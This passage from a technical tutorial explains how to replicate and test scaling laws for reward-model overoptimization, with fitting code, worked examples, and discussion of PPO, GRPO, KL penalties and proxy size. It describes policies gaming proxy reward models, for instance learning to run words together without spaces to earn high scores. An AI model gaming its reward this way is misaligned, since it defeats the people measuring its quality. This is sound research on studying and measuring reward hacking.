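    return np.linalg.lstsq(X, gold[keep], rcond=None)[0]

# kls and golds hold one array per run
pooled = fit(np.concatenate(kls), np.concatenate(golds))
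per_run = np.array([fit(k, g) for k, g in zip(kls, golds)])
```

### Locating the peak

In terms of KL, the peak of the RL form is at

KL = exp(2(α/β − 1))

The RL curve peaks at a KL of e^4, or 55 nats, when α/β = 3, and at e^4.6, or about 99 nats, when α/β = 3.3. An error of 0.1 in α/β shifts the KL of the peak by about 22%, wherever the peak is.

The data constrain this ratio well only if the run goes past the peak. All three curves below have the same gold reward at a KL of 9:

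| α | β | KL 1 | KL 4 | KL 9 | KL 16 | KL 25 | KL 100 | Peak at KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.278 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 141 |
| 0.300 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.322 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 29 |

Up to a KL of 25, the outer curves stay within about 0.05 of the middle one, roughly the standard error of a single point with 500 prompts. By a KL of 100 they are 0.48 apart.

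Suppose the middle curve is the true one, checkpoints are 0.5 apart in d, and each has an independent error of 0.05. The 95% interval for the peak is then about 44 to 71 nats if the run ends at a KL of 100, and about 24 to 260 nats if it ends at 25. Real intervals are wider because the errors of checkpoints from the same run are not independent. As with best-of-n, the code should handle fits with no peak.

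Training for longer therefore helps more than scoring more prompts. For a short run, as with best-of-n, only a lower limit on the peak is worth reporting, along with the gold reward at the last checkpoint.

### KL penalties

With a KL penalty, the optimizer maximizes proxy reward minus λ·KL, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts like early stopping, though they warn that this could depend on hyperparameters. The finding comes from runs in which the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. In those runs, the penalty did raise proxy reward at a given KL. This made the gap between proxy and gold reward larger, so they set λ to zero in all other runs.

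Coste and colleagues tried several penalties with single 44-million-parameter proxies trained on data in which 25% of the labels were wrong. It took λ = 0.2 to stop the decline in gold reward, and this cost a significant amount of final performance. (With conservative combinations of five proxies, λ = 0.01 was enough, at no notable cost.)

Early stopping would have the same effect, so that result is not necessarily a success for the penalty. Suppose proxy reward grows as 1.0·d, roughly the straight line that Gao and colleagues saw at high KL. The penalized reward d − λd² is highest at d = 1/(2λ). For λ = 0.2 this is d = 2.5, a KL of 6 nats. On the example curve with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, gold reward at that point is 0.52, about 70% of the peak height. Gold reward doesn't decline because the policy stops well before the peak. For λ = 0.01 the stopping point is d = 50, which few runs would reach.

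A student can test the early-stopping account by running two or three penalty strengths and plotting gold reward against KL. If the account holds, the curves will overlap but end at different points. A higher curve for the penalized runs would contradict the 2022 result. Penalized runs should stay out of the main fit until this check is done. After that, a run that has settled at one KL should still count as one point in the fit, however many checkpoints it has.

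Small penalties make little difference. Wolf and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, which subtracts only 0.02 from the reward at a KL of 200. Larger penalties don't always prevent overoptimization either. Huang and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with λ = 0.05, and two of their four runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KLs of about 50 and 85. These two runs had higher penalized reward than the others, so the optimization itself worked. But GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces.

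Even without an explicit KL penalty (λ = 0), PPO's clipping discourages large changes from the most recent policy, which slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues say they do not know why this indirect effect seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Because of clipping, PPO with λ = 0 may not be the same condition as another algorithm without a penalty.

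### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods make a response more likely if it scored better than expected, and less likely if it scored worse. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from the response so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples a group of G responses to each prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group, but compares each score with the average of the whole group. RLOO and GRPO save a good deal of memory because they don't need a critic, which is one reason classes now favor them.

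For a response with proxy score r in a group with mean m and standard deviation s, the training signals are

RLOO: (r − m) · G/(G − 1)

GRPO: (r − m)/s

Some versions of GRPO do not divide by s. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, gives the signal as r − m, which is the same as RLOO's signal up to a constant factor. Dividing by s could change the gold curve. For example, if the scores for one prompt are 1.0 and 1.1, and those for another are 0 and 5, subtracting m and dividing by s turns both pairs into −1 and 1. A difference that may be proxy noise then gets as much weight in the policy update as one that is probably real. The division also changes the meaning of λ, because the reward is now in units of s.

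PPO programs for language models usually subtract the penalty λL from the reward, while GRPO usually includes an estimate of KL, often k3, in the loss. Schulman's post covers measuring KL but not training with it, which Zhang (2025) analyzes in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens*. k3 is an unbiased estimate of KL, but on fresh samples its average gradient is the gradient of the KL divergence of the initial policy from the optimized one, the reverse of the intended quantity. k2 is a biased estimate, but its average gradient is correct. Using the same λ in PPO and GRPO therefore does not make two runs comparable.

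Removing the KL penalty from GRPO can also cause training to collapse. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), this happened on tasks where the reward came only at the end, and the error rose during training. Those experiments trained models from scratch, and the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the data. A student whose unpenalized GRPO run collapses could try the same kind of penalty, which stabilizes the updates without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

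*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and code, with two seeds per setting. It notes that GRPO can be more sensitive to reward scaling, clipping, the KL coefficient and group size because it has no critic. On grade-school mathematics, most of the gain came in about the first 500 steps. The two larger models reached a higher KL, with occasional spikes, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at a low KL and had the highest accuracy. A GRPO run therefore needs frequent early checkpoints and a plot of KL against steps to check whether d grows steadily.

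No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the RL form with RLOO or GRPO. Ghosh and colleagues had no gold reward model. Aouad and colleagues, who revisited the 2022 curves most recently, used best-of-n and exponential tilting. Wolf and colleagues ran PPO against a proxy and plotted the curves, but did not fit the formula. PPO is therefore the right choice for a replication. A curve from RLOO or GRPO would be new and probably more interesting, but a mismatch with the RL form could come from the algorithm as easily as from the small models.

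### Variation between runs

Published figures for the spread between seeds measure different things. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with three seeds for their main comparison and showed the standard deviation. They found so little variation that they used one PPO seed elsewhere, although they still averaged over five proxies. Huang and colleagues used four seeds per model size and trained the starting policy, the reward model and the final policy with each, so their two runaway 1-billion-parameter runs could have come from any of the three stages. A student who can do only three or four runs should change the proxy's seed and the PPO seed together. The resulting interval includes both sources of variation, though it does not separate them.

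Averaging runs by step can give a point below the curve that they all follow, because runs reach the same KL at different steps. Two runs that follow the example curve exactly might be at KLs of 10 and 100 at step 3,000, with gold rewards of 0.58 and 0.70. Their average is a gold reward of 0.64 at a KL of 55, where the curve's true value is 0.74.

Wolf and colleagues avoid this by pooling the checkpoints from all eight seeds, sorting them into buckets by KL, and plotting the mean and standard deviation of gold reward in each bucket. This works well in the middle of the range. The buckets at the far end contain only the runs that drifted furthest, which may be the worst ones, so part of an apparent decline can come from the change in which runs are included. Runs whose KL changes slowly also count more than once, because they put several checkpoints in one bucket. Averaging each run's checkpoints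 within a bucket first fixes the repeated counting. Printing the number of runs above each bucket shows where runs drop out, though it doesn't correct for the change.

Fitting the pooled checkpoints has a similar bias, because a point's influence grows with d². With checkpoints 0.5 apart, a run that reaches d = 10 has about 7.5 times the weight of one that stops at d = 5. Averaging the `per_run` coefficients from the code above gives every run equal weight. If this average is far from the pooled fit, one or two long runs probably dominate the pooled fit.

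The checkpoints in a run are not independent observations. Each policy starts from the weights of the one before, so if a policy learns to exploit a flaw in the proxy at step 1,500, every later checkpoint is likely to exploit it too. The checkpoints also share a proxy and a set of evaluation prompts. Eight runs with 20 checkpoints each give 160 points, which regression software will treat as 160 independent observations. If the error were the same at every checkpoint within a run, there would be only eight independent observations, and the software's standard errors would be too small by a factor of about 4.5.

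The uncertainty should therefore be estimated from the differences between runs. With eight runs, the 95% interval for the average α or β is the mean plus or minus 0.84 times the standard deviation of the `per_run` values. Resampling whole runs and refitting the pooled data also works with eight runs. Three runs give only ten distinct resamples, too few for a useful interval, so the student should use the standard deviation with its multiplier of 2.48 and plot all three curves.

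## Testing the published formulas against alternatives

Fitting the best-of-n or RL form will usually give a high R², but this is weak evidence for the formula. R² is the share of the points' spread around their mean that a fit accounts for, and most of that spread comes from the early rise, which any formula with a bend can match.

The table below shows this for points exactly on the best-of-n curve with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, at powers of two up to n = 512 and at n = 1,000. Each formula was refitted to those points and then used to predict gold reward at n = 60,000, where the true value is 0.53.

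| Formula | R² up to n = 1,000 | Largest error | Prediction at n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(α − βd), the best-of-n form | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| d(α − β log(1 + d)) | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| d(α − β log d), the RL form | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| αKL − βKL² | 0.24 | 0.24 | −1.40 |
| αd, a straight line | 0.08 | 0.22 | 1.28 |

The second and third formulas are wrong here, even though their R² values would seem acceptable. A plot of the residuals is more useful than R². For both formulas, the largest error is at n = 2, where measurements are most precise. The quadratic in KL fits poorly because it is approximately linear in KL near KL = 0, where gold reward grows in proportion to √KL.

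### The rivals that Gao and colleagues tried

A student should fit at least the five formulas in the table, including each published form on the other method's data. Another rival puts a power of d in the bracket:

gold reward = d(α − βd^γ)

The formula d(α − βd^γ) is the best-of-n form when γ = 1. As γ approaches zero, it can get arbitrarily close to the RL form, with α and β growing large and nearly cancelling. For example, d(10.3 − 10d^0.01) gives 0.72 at d = 7.4, where the RL form with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 gives 0.74.

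Gao and colleagues wanted a formula for reinforcement learning with a finite slope at the origin, so they tried log(1 + d) and a power law. They rejected log(1 + d) because it extrapolated substantially worse than log d. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient. The power law also has a third coefficient, γ, which was so small in the best fits that the power law was nearly the same as the RL form.

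The power law could have matched the best-of-n form with γ = 1, but the fit to the reinforcement learning data gave a small γ instead. The power law's finite slope at the origin is also less of an advantage than it seems, because in the example above that slope is 10.3, about seven times the ceiling of 1.4 for normally distributed gold scores.

### The extrapolation test

The strongest evidence for either formula is a prediction that Gao and colleagues made before they had the data. They chose the best-of-n form using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curves fitted to the earlier points predicted the new ones well.

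The test is harder than the small increase in d, from 2.4 to 3.2, might suggest. In the table above, the two close alternatives miss the value at n = 60,000 by 0.17 and 0.26, several times their largest errors up to n = 1,000. However, the paper describes alternatives only for the RL form and gives no competing predictions for best-of-n. It also plots the result without giving a numerical error.

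The evidence for the RL form is weaker because the researchers chose it after seeing the high-KL results they used to check its extrapolation.

Reinforcement learning data should nevertheless separate the two published forms much better than best-of-n data, because d covers a wider range. Suppose the true curve is the RL form with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Fitting the best-of-n form to points at d = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives an R² of 0.97. At d = 10, a KL of 100 nats, the fitted curve predicts −0.18, but the true value is 0.70. A run that goes well past its peak can therefore rule out the best-of-n form even with fairly noisy scores.

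### No formula for proxy scores

Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. For best-of-n, the scores were nearly linear in d but slightly concave, and a linear fit did not work well. Fitting the gold formulas to the proxy scores gave a much lower β for best-of-n, and the fits underestimated proxy scores at higher KL for both methods. After a bend at low KL, the scores grew roughly in proportion to √KL. Some very small proxies and data sets gave outliers.

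The interpretation of α described earlier is loose because it relies on the slope of the proxy score, which depends on where the student measures it.

A plausible explanation for the concave shape in best-of-n is that the proxy scores have a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution. Normally distributed scores would give a curve that bends slightly upward, as in the Gaussian simulation. A student can check the tail with a histogram. Best-of-n needs no formula for proxy scores, because the student can compute the winners' mean proxy score directly from the pool.

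### Why a good fit at low KL means little

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proved that under exponential tilting and mild conditions on the scores, gold reward at small KL is

gold reward ≈ A√KL + B·KL

With α = A and β = −B, this is the best-of-n form. It consists of the first two terms of a series, so it will fit almost any smooth curve close enough to the origin. The two coefficients depend on how gold and proxy scores vary together. If J is the centered gold score and Z is the proxy score, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, then

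A = √2 · E[JZ] and B = E[JZ²] − (2/3) · E[JZ] · E[Z³]

The first term of B is negative when responses with extreme proxy scores, high or low, have below-average gold scores. The second term corrects for a skewed proxy distribution. In the earlier gentle-downturn simulation, these formulas give A = 0.99 and B = −0.40, which match the exact curve.

Choi and colleagues tested the approximation on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, up to a KL of 0.10 nats. In that range, replacing the two-term curve with a cubic or a spline changed the average error by at most 0.00002, which is too little to tell the formulas apart. Best-of-n falls almost entirely outside the range, because even n = 2 has a KL of about 0.19. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-n points they examined were inside it.

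Their result therefore explains why gold curves start out in this shape, but not why the shape should hold at 6 or 10 nats. It also does not show that a curve with a negative B will eventually fall, because the next terms of the series could flatten it instead.

Trained policies may not follow the tilting path either. Choi and colleagues ran a small experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. The policy gained about half as much as tilting did at the same KL.

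### Direct preference methods and other later tests

The best-known later test of the RL form is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths to vary the KL. They measured win rates by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with reference summaries for 256 held-out posts.

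Performance rose and then fell for most combinations of method and model size, although the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The RL form had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL, which supports a curve that starts in proportion to √KL and then bends. It fit only about as well as a quadratic in √KL, so the result does not support the logarithm.

The measurements may have been too noisy to show which formula fits better. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so one curve cannot distinguish formulas whose predictions differ by less than that. Rafailov and colleagues report no extrapolation test. Anyone repeating their fit should first subtract the initial policy's win rate, which is usually not zero.

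The RL form is flexible enough that researchers have used it with other horizontal axes. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted it against the square root of the reverse KL divergence, which is the divergence of the initial policy from the optimized one. *RePO* (2025) introduces another preference-training method, which uses no reference model and so has no KL to measure. It instead sets d to the average gap between the policy's implicit rewards for preferred and rejected responses. A good fit on such an axis is weak evidence about whether √KL is the right measure of optimization.

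Other recent work reproduces overoptimization without testing the formulas. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* finds the best-of-n peak from gold and proxy scores directly. If Q(u) is again the mean gold reward at proxy quantile u, the peak is the n that satisfies

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

A student who only wants to locate a peak within the sampled range can use this equation instead of the formulas. No work published since 2022 appears to repeat the advance prediction with other models, so a student who repeated it carefully would add something new.

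### A student version

A small extrapolation test takes four steps:

1. Before looking at the results, write down the candidate formulas, the KL cut-off and the error measure.
2. Fit every formula to the points below the cut-off.
3. Predict the points above it and compute each formula's root-mean-square error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on resampled prompts, and count how often each formula has the smaller error.

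The order matters because a student who tries several cut-offs can usually find one that favors the expected formula. The power law is best left out of a small test, since a few points at low KL cannot determine its exponent.

This code uses the arrays `ns` and `curves` from the best-of-n section. It drops n = 2 because the RL form is unreliable near the origin.

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
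keep = ns >= 4
n, c = ns[keep], curves[:, keep]
kl = np.log(n) - (n - 1) / n
d = np.sqrt(kl)
forms = [np.column_stack([d, -d**2]),            # best-of-n form
         np.column_stack([d, -d * np.log1p(d)]), # log(1 + d)
         np.column_stack([d, -d * np.log(d)]),   # RL form
         d[:, None],                             # straight line
         np.column_stack([kl, -kl**2])]          # quadratic in KL
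low = n <= 32

def errors(g):
    out = []
    for X in forms:
        coef = np.linalg.lstsq(X[low], g[low], rcond=None)[0]
        out.append(g[~low] - X[~low] @ coef)
    return np.array(out)

P = len(c)
boot = np.array([errors(c[rng.integers(P, size=P)].mean(axis=0))
                 for _ in range(5000)])
rmse = np.sqrt((boot**2).mean(axis=2))
first_beats_second = (rmse[:, 0] < rmse[:, 1]).mean()
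miss = np.quantile(boot.mean(axis=2), [0.025, 0.975], axis=0)
```

The last line gives a 95% interval for each formula's average difference between measured and predicted gold reward (measured minus predicted). The interval is necessary because the formula with the smallest error may still be wrong.

The points above and below the cut-off share errors, which can make the predictions look better than they are. A stricter test fits the formula on half of the prompts and evaluates it on the other half. Choi and colleagues made 50 random splits of this kind, but used 30% of the items for fitting and 70% for testing. The splits reuse the same data, so the spread of results across them is not a standard error.

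For reinforcement learning, the student should set the cut-off in KL instead of training steps, and resample whole runs as well as prompts.

### An example that ends in a tie

Suppose a student has 100 prompts with 512 responses each and measures these mean gold rewards (the numbers are invented):

| n | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

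Fitting the five formulas up to n = 32 and predicting the last three points gives:

| Formula | R² up to n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 | n = 256 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n form | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.018 |
| log(1 + d) | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.021 |
| RL form | 0.996 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.045 |
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| Quadratic in KL | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.48 | 0.87 |

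The best-of-n form has the smallest error, but the difference from log(1 + d) is negligible. Under the noise assumptions used earlier for best-of-n, each form would have the smaller error in about half of the resamples. The average misses are 0.016 for the best-of-n form and −0.019 for log(1 + d), each with a standard error of about 0.026, so the data are compatible with both.

The RL form does worse, with an average miss of −0.042, but its 95% interval also includes zero. Only the straight line and the quadratic in KL clearly fail. The student has therefore shown that the curve bends, but not which formula describes the bend.

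If either the best-of-n form or log(1 + d) were exactly right, about 430 prompts would give an 80% chance of ruling out the other. That requires 220,000 responses, or about 12 A100 hours at the rate Coste and colleagues reported. A larger n also helps, because the two predictions differ by 0.06 at n = 256 and by 0.18 at n = 4,096, but each prompt then needs at least eight times as many responses. More data could also show that both formulas are wrong.

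When a student finds that one formula fits significantly better than the others, the number of formulas tested matters, because with enough comparisons one will look significant by chance. When Aouad and colleagues compared formulas for the effect of data quantity, they used paired tests on the same prompts and adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons. Some of their formulas still nearly tied.

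A careful report of the example might read:

We fitted five formulas to gold reward at n = 4 to 32 on 100 prompts, then used them to predict gold reward at n = 64 to 256. A straight line in d and a quadratic in KL failed. The best-of-n form and a form with log(1 + d) had errors of 0.018 and 0.021, and each did better in about half of the resamples. The RL form had an error of 0.045, but we cannot rule it out. Gold reward was still rising at n = 256.

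Writing that "gold reward followed the published best-of-n law (R² = 0.998)" would mislead readers, because the alternative formula log(1 + d) has the same R². A high R² can still be useful if the report presents it as a description of the data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports an R² of 95.2% for a formula relating model sizes to policy quality across 16 configurations, and describes the fit as a summary of those runs, not a prediction for new ones.

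## How the coefficients change with reward model size

The remaining claim from 2022 is that α and β change predictably as the proxy grows.

### The 2022 sweep

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the policy and the comparisons fixed. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit all sizes, and only β varied, following a clear trend. β fell with size under both methods, so larger proxies allowed more optimization before gold reward declined.

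The paper gives the coefficients only as points on a graph, so a student comparing numbers has to read them off it and should label them as graph readings.

Near-chance accuracy was a sound reason to exclude the two proxy reward models below 3 million parameters, but excluding points because they are off the trend makes any trend look cleaner. A student should set a threshold for accuracy on held-out pairs before fitting any curves, and report every proxy that falls below it.

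With the RL α held at 0.3, lowering β from 0.12 to 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from a KL of 20 nats to 55 and then 245. A run that stops at 100 nats would show a decline for the first two proxies but not the third.

### What three or four sizes can test

The simplest test is whether the raw curves of larger proxies peak higher and at larger d. If size made no difference, three sizes would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and four sizes one time in 24.

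Testing the trend in the coefficients is harder. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of proxy size relative to a reference size, and suppose that

α = a₀ + a₁x and β = b₀ + b₁x

Substituting these into the best-of-n form gives a joint fit to all sizes at once:

gold reward = a₀d + a₁xd − b₀d² − b₁xd²

This is linear in its four coefficients, so ordinary least squares still works:

```python
import numpy as np

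# d: the shared grid; g[k, j]: mean gold reward of size k at d[j]
x = np.log10(np.array([14, 160, 1400]) / 160)
D = np.tile(d, len(x))
S = np.repeat(x, len(d))
M = np.column_stack([D, S * D, -D**2, -S * D**2])
a0, a1, b0, b1 = np.linalg.lstsq(M, g.ravel(), rcond=None)[0]
```

When every size uses the same values of n, the joint fit gives the same answer as fitting each size separately and then drawing least-squares lines through the α and β values. The joint fit is more useful for reinforcement learning, where each run reaches different KLs and the 2022 result suggests a shared α. For that fit, the student replaces D² with D log D and drops the column for a₁, which leaves three coefficients. KL must be in nats per response, because α can be constant in one unit but not in another.

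A line fitted to α or β across three reward model sizes has only one degree of freedom left, because fitting each size separately gives three values of each coefficient. With four sizes, it has two. If all 24 points (three sizes with eight values of n each) are fitted together, regression software will subtract four coefficients and report 20 degrees of freedom, which overstates the evidence for a trend with size. R² is nearly useless with three sizes, because three random numbers give an R² above 0.9 about one time in five.

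### An example with three sizes

Suppose a student trains Pythia proxies with 14 million, 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using five seeds each. Each size is roughly ten times the previous one, so x is close to −1, 0 and 1. The averages below are invented, and the spread between seeds gives each α and β a standard error of 0.04.

| Proxy size | α | β | Gold reward at n = 16 | At n = 256 | Peak at n ≈ | Peak height |
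|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 160 million | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 12,000 | 1.26 |

The fitted lines are α = 0.79 + 0.085x and β = 0.22 − 0.075x. The line for β has an R² of 0.99, but the 95% interval for its slope runs from −0.19 to 0.04 if the student estimates the error from the three points' distances to the line. The interval is this wide because the t multiplier with one degree of freedom is 12.7.

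The seeds give a better estimate of the error. Fifteen proxies across three sizes leave 12 degrees of freedom for the spread within sizes, and the multiplier drops to 2.18. The interval for the slope of β is then −0.14 to −0.01, so the student can conclude that β falls with size. This interval doesn't include the error from the choice of prompts, which the student can add by resampling the prompts and using the same resample for every size.

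The shape of the fall in β remains unknown. The middle β is 0.015 below the average of the outer two, with a 95% interval from 0.12 below to 0.09 above. If β fell from 0.30 to 0.15 between the first two sizes and then stayed there, the middle β would be 0.075 below the average, which is well inside the interval.

A power law, in which the logarithm of β is linear in x, fits the three values even better than the straight line does. At 14 billion parameters, the line predicts a β of 0.07 and the power law predicts 0.11. The line would also reach zero at about 140 billion parameters, beyond which the formula has no peak, so the line cannot be right at every size.

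Gao and colleagues say that their trends allow predictions for larger reward models from smaller ones. A student can test this by predicting the largest proxy from the two smaller ones, and gold reward at an n the student can reach is a fairer target than the location of the peak. In the example, the predicted β is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.09. Combined with the predicted α of 0.90, it puts the peak at an n of about 3.5 million instead of 12,000. At n = 256, the predicted gold reward is 1.37 and the measured value is 1.17.

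The raw curves also distinguish reward model sizes more clearly than the coefficients do. The smallest and largest proxies differ in β by 2.7 standard errors. If the errors in α and β have the 0.97 correlation found earlier for best-of-n, their gold rewards at n = 256 differ by about seven standard errors. A report should therefore present the curves first and treat the coefficient trends as a summary of them.

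Five Pythia sizes with three seeds each is probably a better design for testing a logarithmic trend than three sizes with five seeds. Both take the same number of training runs and can share the same best-of-n pool. With five sizes, the standard error of the slope is about 20% higher, but each line has three residual degrees of freedom instead of one. A narrow range of sizes would not help much. On the example's line, β would differ by only 0.03 between the 70- and 160-million-parameter proxies that Wolf and colleagues used.

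### What else changes with size

Small pretrained models differ from large ones in depth, width and the share of parameters in the token embeddings. The three Pythia models in the example have about 1 million, 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters in their layers, so the steps between them are factors of about 70 and 14, compared with 11 and 9 for total parameters. Values of β that lie on a straight line against the logarithm of one count will therefore curve against the logarithm of the other. A trend that appears under only one count is weak evidence for a logarithmic law.

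Training settings can also produce a false trend. Coste and colleagues list one learning rate, 10⁻⁵, for all three proxy sizes. If that rate suits one size better than another, part of the apparent size effect comes from tuning. The conference version of the 2022 paper lists a learning rate multiplier for reward models but not what it multiplies, so Gao and colleagues may have used a different rate for each size. A student can try three learning rates per size and choose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs with clean labels, before looking at any gold curves.

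*(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), warns that the equation, the training setup and the optimization method can each change the fitted law. In a student's experiment, all three can interact with proxy size.

Large proxies can also make the policy change more slowly during training, which is why Coste and colleagues doubled the number of PPO steps for their largest one. At equal steps, a policy trained against a large proxy may overoptimize less just because it has moved less from its starting point. Plotting against KL removes this problem if the runs cover the same KL range.

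Their main size comparison reports final gold reward at a fixed budget (n = 12,500 for best-of-n) rather than α and β. A final score combines the early gain with the later loss, so the apparent effect of size depends on where the experiment stops. In the example above, the largest proxy leads the smallest by 0.51 at n = 16 and by 1.04 at n = 256. The comparison supports the claim that larger proxies do better, but it cannot show how either coefficient changes.

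Part of the fall in β could come from the shrinking size gap between the proxy and gold models, because the synthetic method probably underestimates overoptimization more when the two are close in size. Human judges might therefore see a smaller improvement from larger proxies than the gold scores show. The largest proxy in the 2022 sweep had half as many parameters as the gold model. A student with a 7-billion-parameter gold model can check whether the trend holds without the 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, though that leaves even fewer sizes to compare.

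### Larger judges and held-out accuracy

Bigger reward models also mostly helped in experiments with larger models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters under the same training recipe. The largest gave the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, while the policy trained against the smallest tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports mixed results. A 32-billion-parameter reward model beat a 9-billion-parameter one on reasoning tasks, but the smaller one did clearly better on AlignBench, another test of response quality. Neither comparison used a gold reward model or fitted α and β.

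*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* is closer to the 2022 design. Its proxies are judges that read two stories and write which is better, instead of scoring each one. The researchers trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. They used each judge to train a policy by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices. The gold judge compared the resulting policies, and the researchers converted its choices to Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

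Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters that answered directly, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. With "Thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning first, the policy's rating fell from 1488 to 1437 when the judge grew from 8 to 14 billion parameters.

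Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict these results by itself. Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. A checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3%.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge is confounded because they also differed in training method and the gold judge answers directly. When a different model judged 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, which is too close to half to favor either kind. Still, the results are reason enough to rank proxies by a measured gold curve rather than by held-out accuracy.

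The formula for these ratings has six coefficients, fitted to 16 configurations. The coefficients are an intercept, a slope for policy size and a slope for judge size, plus an adjustment to each for Thinking judges. This is equivalent to fitting Thinking and non-Thinking judges separately, with three coefficients and eight configurations each. The researchers varied judge size only with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and policy size only with a 4-billion-parameter judge, so the data cannot show whether judge size matters as much for policies of other sizes.

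The fit's individual predictions are less accurate than its R² of 95.2% suggests. For direct judges, it predicts a gain of 136 Elo points per doubling of judge size, but the measured gain from 4 to 8 billion parameters was 46. Each configuration was trained only once, so we can't tell how much of the difference is noise. With so little data, the formula can only describe those runs, and a student who fits four coefficients to three proxy sizes has even less evidence for a general law.

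### Policy size

The evidence on policy size is even more limited, coming from only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to peak sooner. They saw similar results with proxy reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy also moved away from its starting point more slowly, with a lower KL after the same number of steps.

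Gao and colleagues suggest one explanation that treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior. On this view, a larger policy may just model the human demonstrations better, without putting more pressure on the proxy. They did not test this idea, and in the post announcing the paper they call their evidence on policy size "very preliminary".

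A line fits any two points exactly, so two policy sizes can't test whether the trend is a line, and these two sizes differ by only a factor of five. If β changed with policy size as fast as it changes with proxy size in the example above, the difference would be about 0.05. A student would probably not detect that difference with a standard error of 0.04 for each β.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports that larger policies peaked earlier when trained against a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge. Policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their best gold rating near the end of runs of about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. This does not contradict the 2022 result, because the peaks are measured in steps rather than KL and the training method is different. Still, a peak found with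 one policy may not hold for a larger one. Testing this with best-of-n requires a new pool of responses for each policy, so it takes much more compute than adding another proxy.

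## How the coefficients change with the amount of preference data

Training on more comparisons can improve a proxy, as can adding parameters. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues trained proxies at every combination of model size and data size. For reinforcement learning, they varied the amount of data at only one proxy size, 12 million parameters. More data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β changed less cleanly with data size than with proxy size.

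The published plots of the coefficients against data size cover only best-of-n and average over all proxy sizes. A student who varies the data for one proxy can use these plots to compare the general direction in which the coefficients change, but not their values.

### The 2,000-comparison threshold

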